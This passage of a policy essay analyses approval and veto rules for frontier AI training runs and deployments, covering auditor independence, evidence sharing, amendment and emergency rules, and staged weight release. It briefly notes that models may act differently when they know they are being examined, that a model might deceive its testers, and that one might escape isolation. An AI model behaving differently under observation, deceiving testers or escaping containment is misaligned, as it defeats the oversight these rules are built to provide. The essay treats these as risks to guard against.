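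OpenAI made its own proposal in late 2026. InfoCom reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They left open how to enforce this and what role governments should have, so the proposal doesn't specify who would approve the demonstration. If the developer judges its own demonstration, it still authorises alone. If a regulator or a panel of competitors judges it, that body gains a veto, which competitors would have an obvious reason to misuse.

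The choice of measurement could also give someone a hidden veto or let a developer avoid the rule. OpenAI suggests basing the levels partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. As long as only D can measure whether its model has reached a threshold, D also decides whether anyone else gets to vote.

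In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, published a draft international treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computing in a training run and track AI chips to verify compliance. No coalition of developers and regulators could authorise a run above the limit, so the important approval rule would be the one for raising the limit.

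An international agency that could order a pause in smaller training runs would raise a similar question. If any one state's objection could trigger a pause, every state would hold a veto over every other state's developers. If a pause required a majority vote, a run could continue even if some states considered it dangerous. The treaty would therefore need to set the agency's voting rule to fully define its power to pause runs.

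### The arrangements compared

In the table, the developer's refusal counts as a block in every case because no arrangement lets outsiders start the developer's run. "Afterwards" means the action can begin before the blocking party intervenes.

| Arrangement | Authorising coalitions | Other blocking coalitions | Inside one company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Leadership alone | The board, afterwards | Yes |
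| OpenAI releases under the 2025 agreements | Leadership and the safety committee, if its approval right covers releases | The safety committee | Nearly; the nonprofit and the company share almost all directors |
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training | All the senior reviewers together | Any reviewer, unless leadership can overrule it | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy in 2025 | Chief executive and scaling officer | Either of the two | Yes |
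| Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 | The company with an internal governance body | That body | Yes |
| White House Accord | The developer alone | None outside the company | Yes; the auditor is outside but has no vote |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI alone | None outside the company | Yes; the evaluators are outside but have no vote |
| US and UK government testing | The developer alone | None | Yes; the institutes are outside but have no vote |
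| EU AI Act | The developer alone | The Commission, afterwards and only in the EU | No |
| California and New York laws | The developer alone | None without a court | Yes; the states are outside but have no vote |
| China's rules for public services | Developer and regulator | The regulator | No |
| OpenAI's proposal for capability levels | The developer and an approver not yet named | The approver | Undecided |

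## Choosing a rule for a training run and for a deployment

A designer can check mathematically whether a list of forbidden coalitions is compatible with a list of tolerated absences, but has to draw up both lists by judgement. The check assumes that the parties are really separate, that they know what they are voting on, that the action has clear limits, and that nobody can change the rule partway through. The designer has to secure all four conditions for the lists to be of much use.

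### Who counts as a separate party

Two auditors with different names may still act as one. The designer can check by asking who owns each auditor, who pays it, who chooses its staff and where its evidence comes from. Common ownership is the easiest case, because parties with the same owner should share one vote.

The other ties vary in degree. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales and takes the lowest as the overall grade.

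| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the audited system | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
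| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared model, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from hardware that proves which program produced them |

An audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses D's model to read D's account of events, even if the auditor was appointed by a regulator and has strong legal powers. An auditor that won't disclose its AI tools gets at most 1 on the second scale.

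Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote the protocol for audits of AI agents, such as one that checks invoices, but the scales fit training runs fairly well. Their suggested minimum for safety-critical uses (3, 2 and 3) is provisional. None of OpenAI's embedded evaluators would get a 3 for control, because OpenAI chose them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

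The grades compare an auditor with the system it audits. Under a two-auditor requirement, A1 and A2 must also be independent of each other. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n auditors whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was equivalent to only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Three auditors with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

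Those judges scored pieces of text, so the figure is only a rough guide to audits. But auditors do rely on AI. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that their AI agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". A1 and A2 should therefore use models from different vendors, and people should repeat the checks that the decision depends on. The protocol also requires a named person, not an AI system, to sign the audit's opinion.

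Payment is harder to fix. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, bars evaluators from taking payment that depends on their findings and from having significant other business with AI companies. D could still pay an ordinary fee, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please D. The forum also asks for funding that continues after an unflattering report. If an independent body paid the auditors from a levy on all developers, their funding would continue after such a report and D would not control the fee.

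Even well-paid auditors can become too friendly with the people they audit. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls putting them alongside a company's employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. Rotating the on-site auditors would also be sensible.

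#### Too few auditors

Suppose five developers each start two large runs a year, and each run needs approval at the start and at three renewals. That makes 40 decisions a year, or 120 reviews if three auditors examine each. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR has six people working at Anthropic alone. Maurice Chiodo, who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

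Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few qualified people to staff a demanding regime such as the one proposed in Massachusetts, where auditors would evaluate catastrophic risks about every four months. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she is drafting would let the government do some of the work until there are enough auditors.

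That is a reasonable transition, but it can break an approval rule. If R also fills A3's place, R has two votes, so D needs only R and one other auditor. The temporary auditor should therefore come from a government body that does not answer to R.

### What each party sees before it votes

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies what they could not publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) describes what this could include before a run.

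| What D shares | What it helps others judge | Why D might not publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | When testers need to be ready | Rivals could infer release dates |
| Planned computing | Whether the run crosses a legal threshold | It reveals costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Risks such as biological capabilities | Rivals could copy it, or copyright holders sue |
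| Expected capabilities and risks | Whether the model will approach a danger threshold | It reveals likely performance |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Whether D would notice a surprise | It may expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner and size of the computing clusters | Whether D is training anything undisclosed | It reveals costs and may help attackers |
| Security measures | Whether D can prevent theft and sabotage | It may help attackers |

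Belfield would also have D name the testers and state how much time and support they will get. R can then check whether D kept its word.

R can check several of these items against one another. Suppose D reports 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If D applies to use only 5 × 10²⁵, R should ask what the chips will be doing for the other two-thirds of the time.

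Belfield considers what to tell the public and governments, and does not propose giving anybody a vote. For a joint approval rule, the important distinction is between the voters and everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If METR were A1, it could vote based on what it had seen. But if A2 and R saw only the published version, they would have to trust A1, and all three approvals would depend on A1's judgement.

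So D may redact what the public sees, but not what another voter sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material on site to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. One person from each voting party could inspect it this way.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. Auditors also need records of ordinary use, because models can behave differently when they are being examined. Krywko reports that Transluce found models somewhat more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI laboratory's employees, although the effects were small on average.

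Some material may stay closed to everyone. According to CNA, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture even from METR. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A voting auditor could record the same information on its approval form. The designer should also list the evidence that every voter must have and make an approval invalid without it, so that D delays its own run if it withholds anything on the list.

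### What an approval covers

An approval with vague limits can cover actions nobody considered. D could continue training an approved model for another year, or offer a model to 50 million users after it was tested with 500. The signed description therefore has to set precise limits, and the rule has to specify which changes need another vote.

| | Training run | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The approval names | Computing budget, kinds of data, training methods, clusters, security and monitoring | Model version, safeguards, tools, set of users and means of access |
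| D needs a new approval for | More computing, a riskier kind of data, a new training method, weaker security, or capabilities above the forecast | Changed weights, weaker safeguards, new tools such as internet access, or more users than the limit |
| D does not need one for | Using less computing, repairing hardware, or adding monitors | Adding safeguards, removing users, or returning to an approved version that is still considered safe |

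D could still get round these limits in small steps. It could split a large run into two that each fall below the threshold, or change a model slightly every week. The computing budget should therefore count all the training behind a model, including the training of any earlier model D built it on. For deployments, the auditors should compare each update with the last version they approved, not with last week's update.

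*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. This works well for assumptions about things a machine can measure, such as the amount of computing or the hash of the weights, but less well for one such as "the model does not try to deceive its testers". If D alone could decide whether that assumption still held, D would also control whether its own approval lapsed. Any voter should therefore be able to report a failed assumption and so pause the action until the others have looked at the evidence.

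### Who can change the rule

A coalition that can amend an approval rule can also authorise the action, as the example of the chips' manufacturer showed. The designer therefore has to check the amendment rule against the list of forbidden coalitions too.

Suppose a run needs approval from D, R and two auditors, but any three of the five parties can amend the rule. D, A1 and A2 could remove R's veto and start the run immediately, and R and two auditors could remove D's veto. Every coalition that satisfies the original rule has at least three members, so in effect any three of the five parties can authorise the run. This raises the number of authorising coalitions from four to 16. With the earlier error rates of 10 per cent, it lets through about thirty times as many dangerous runs.

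A delay before amendments take effect gives those who were outvoted time to protest, but it doesn't change which coalitions can pass an amendment. It is safer if every amendment, including one to the amendment procedure, needs approval from the same coalition as the riskiest action under the rule.

A coalition that can make the rule *stricter* can block every run by demanding something impossible. Only coalitions that can already block should have this power. The stricter version should expire after a fixed period unless the full coalition confirms it, because otherwise one refusal could become permanent.

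#### Replacing a party

If D could dismiss auditors and choose their successors, it could install two friendly ones, and the real rule would be "D AND R". Giving the job to an appointments body C is better, but C then has power over the result even without a vote:

- Authorise: D AND R AND (C OR at least two auditors)
- Block: D OR R OR (C AND at least two auditors)

The auditors can no longer block a run that C wants, because C can replace them. To prevent this, C could draw new auditors by lot from a public register, dismiss them only for listed reasons, and let them finish any review they had begun. California may soon have a suitable register. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September the governor signed a law creating one for AI evaluators.

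D has legitimate reasons to object to some people. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Under a joint approval rule, D should be able to raise these objections, and C should decide whether they are justified.

#### Emergencies

An emergency exception should let people stop or restrict an action, but not start or extend one. D can then take a model offline or return to an approved version at once, which deals with most urgent faults. If somebody occasionally needs a new capability quickly, perhaps to defend against a cyberattack, the full coalition can meet within hours, but silence should still count as refusal. Shortening the deadline is much less dangerous than shrinking the coalition, because D would have a reason to declare an emergency if that let a smaller coalition approve the action.

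### Design one: a large training run

Suppose D wants to train its largest model yet. A wrong approval could create a system that escapes its isolated environment, while a wrong refusal leaves expensive chips idle. D can save its progress, so a pause is costly but reversible. D still pays the auditors.

- **Forbidden coalitions:** D with all three auditors, because it pays them; R with all three auditors, because outsiders should not start D's run; and D and R with any one auditor, because R may have grown too close to D.
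- **Tolerated absences:** any one auditor.
- **Minimal authorising coalitions:** D and R with any two auditors.
- **Minimal blocking coalitions:** D, R, or any two auditors.
- **Silence:** counts as refusal.

This is the running example's rule, and it is the only one that fits the lists. Every coalition it refuses is forbidden or part of a forbidden coalition, and every coalition it accepts must be able to authorise if one auditor may be absent.

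The chips receive the computing budget in four equal allowances, and the same coalition has to approve each one. If each renewal has the 98 per cent chance of approval used earlier, a harmless run has a 94 per cent chance of getting all three renewals without interruption. R or any auditor can also pause the run for 72 hours, but only once on the same evidence.

Most gaps in such a rule appear after the run has started, so it is worth working through what could happen:

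| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The allowance runs out when only D, R and A1 have signed | The run saves its progress and waits |
| A3 pauses the run and nobody else objects within 72 hours | The run resumes with what is left of its allowance |
| A3 pauses the run and A2 also objects | The run stays stopped until D, R and two auditors approve a restart, so A2 or A3 has to change its mind |
| The model passes its forecast capabilities halfway through an allowance | The approval lapses, and D has to apply again with new test results |
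| R closes for two months | The run stops at the end of its allowance |

No rule can avoid the last result as long as the coalition of D and its auditors remains forbidden. If R expects to close, it can review the run early and sign one more allowance, but it can no longer refuse that allowance later.

A pause also needs a definition. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned run while smaller training and testing continued. A similar exception makes sense here because D may need to test the saved model to find out what went wrong. The pause should stop further training of that model but allow tests in an isolated environment within a small compute limit.

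### Design two: a deployment in stages

D now wants to offer the finished model to the public and may later publish its weights. D can withdraw the model from a few vetted users within minutes, but withdrawing it from millions of customers is harder, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Each stage of release therefore gets its own approval rule.

OpenAI has used a first stage of this kind. According to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, before a general release.

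| | Preview for vetted users | General access through D's servers | Release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Three | Three | Four |
| Forbidden coalitions | Everyone except R; everyone except D | The same, and D and R with one auditor | Everyone except R; everyone except D; D and R with two auditors |
| Tolerated absences | All the auditors | Any one auditor | Any one auditor |
| Minimal authorising coalitions | D and R, unless two auditors object | D and R with two auditors | D and R with three auditors |
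| Minimal blocking coalitions | D; R; two auditors, by objecting | D; R; any two auditors | D; R; any two auditors |
| Silence | R's silence stops the preview, the auditors' does not | Stops the release | Stops the release |

The preview requires little from the auditors, who are scarce. They have 14 days to object, and the approval caps the number of users so that D cannot turn the preview into a general release. {D, R} can authorise the preview and any two auditors can stop it, so the rule must state that two objections override any approvals. Each of the three auditors can approve, object or stay silent, which makes 27 combinations. If D and R approve, the preview goes ahead in 20 of these and stops in the other seven, so no case is undecided.

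Any coalition that can approve one stage should also be able to approve the earlier ones, so that nobody can skip a stage because a later one has a looser rule. A coalition that can release the weights includes at least two of the original three auditors, so it could also have approved general access. A coalition that can approve general access has two auditors in favour, so at most one can object, and the coalition could also have approved the preview.

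#### Releasing the weights

A fourth auditor wasn't worth its fee for the training run, but it probably is for the weights. If each outsider errs 10 per cent of the time independently, and D approves everything it proposes, requiring three of four auditors instead of two of three reduces wrong approvals from 0.28 to 0.037 per cent. Wrong refusals rise only from 12.5 to 14.7 per cent. If misleading evidence deceives everyone in 2 per cent of dangerous cases, the proportional reduction in wrong approvals is much smaller, from 2.27 to 2.04 per cent, so at least two of the auditors should run their own tests.

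The fourth auditor also stops D, R and one auditor from getting two versions approved. If D and R conspire with two auditors, they can still show one version to A3 and the other to A4, but a public record of every signed hash would let A3 and A4 notice.

Of the 64 coalitions of six parties, 59 can block the release, including the five that can authorise it. The lists again leave only one possible rule. Any coalition without D, R and at least three auditors is contained in a forbidden one, and every coalition with them must be able to authorise because one auditor may be absent.

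The auditors have to test the model without D's filters and monitors, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The approval also cannot limit who uses the model or for what purpose, because D cannot enforce such limits after the weights are released.

A 30-day wait between the last signature and publication would give the parties a final chance to withdraw their approval. The system would count the signatures at the end of the wait. If A1 withdrew and only two other auditors had signed, the release would stop. If all four auditors had signed, it could still go ahead without A1, so the wait doesn't give A1 a veto.

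### The case for fewer vetoes

Both designs let R alone stop D. There is a good case that this is a mistake, based on delay, rivals and responsibility.

Suppose R and each of three auditors independently have an 80 per cent chance of finishing a review within 30 days. If D needs R and two auditors, 28 per cent of applications are late even if every reviewer approves. If D needs any three of the four reviewers, 18 per cent are late. Irwin notes that critics often accuse the US Food and Drug Administration of approving medicines too slowly because of bureaucracy and funding problems. An AI regulator could have the same problems, and D's competitors abroad could keep training while D waited.

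A veto also gives outsiders a reason to try to capture the party that holds it. A rival of D that gained influence over R could stop all of D's runs. If R had no veto, the rival would have to win over two parties. The rules can favour large companies even without corruption, because small developers are less able to afford months of review. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) mentions a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology that warns of both capture and "regulatory moats".

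The argument about responsibility is the most worrying because, if it is right, adding approvers could make a run less safe. Each signatory can blame the others after an accident, and may check less carefully beforehand because the others are checking too. Suppose shared responsibility raises the error rate of R and each of the three auditors from 10 to 20 per cent. They would then approve 2.1 per cent of dangerous runs and stop 28 per cent of safe ones. If R and a single auditor both had to approve, and each still erred only 10 per cent of the time, they would approve 1 per cent of dangerous runs and stop 19 per cent of safe ones.

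Good administration can answer part of this case. A developer can prepare for a published deadline, although silence must still count as refusal when the deadline passes. R should publish its reasons for refusing and apply the same tests to every developer, so that any bias against D is visible. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on outside business also helps, since it covers an auditor's work for D's rivals as well as for D. To keep responsibility clear, the law can hold D fully liable regardless of what the others signed, and each auditor can state which tests it ran itself.

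None of this shows that R needs a veto. Both designs give R one because D pays the auditors, so the designer does not trust D and the auditors to decide without R. If the rule instead required D and any three of the four outsiders, the only new authorising coalition would be D with all three auditors. At the earlier error rates, and with D approving everything, this change would reduce wrong refusals from 12.5 to 5.2 per cent and raise wrong approvals from 0.28 to 0.37 per cent. Training could also continue while R was closed.

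For training runs and general access, that would be a good exchange if an independent fund paid the auditors and a neutral body appointed them. As long as D hires them, the error rates for independent parties don't apply to that coalition, and R should keep its veto. In either case, R should keep its veto over the release of weights, because nobody can take the weights back if the auditors turn out to be less independent than they seemed.
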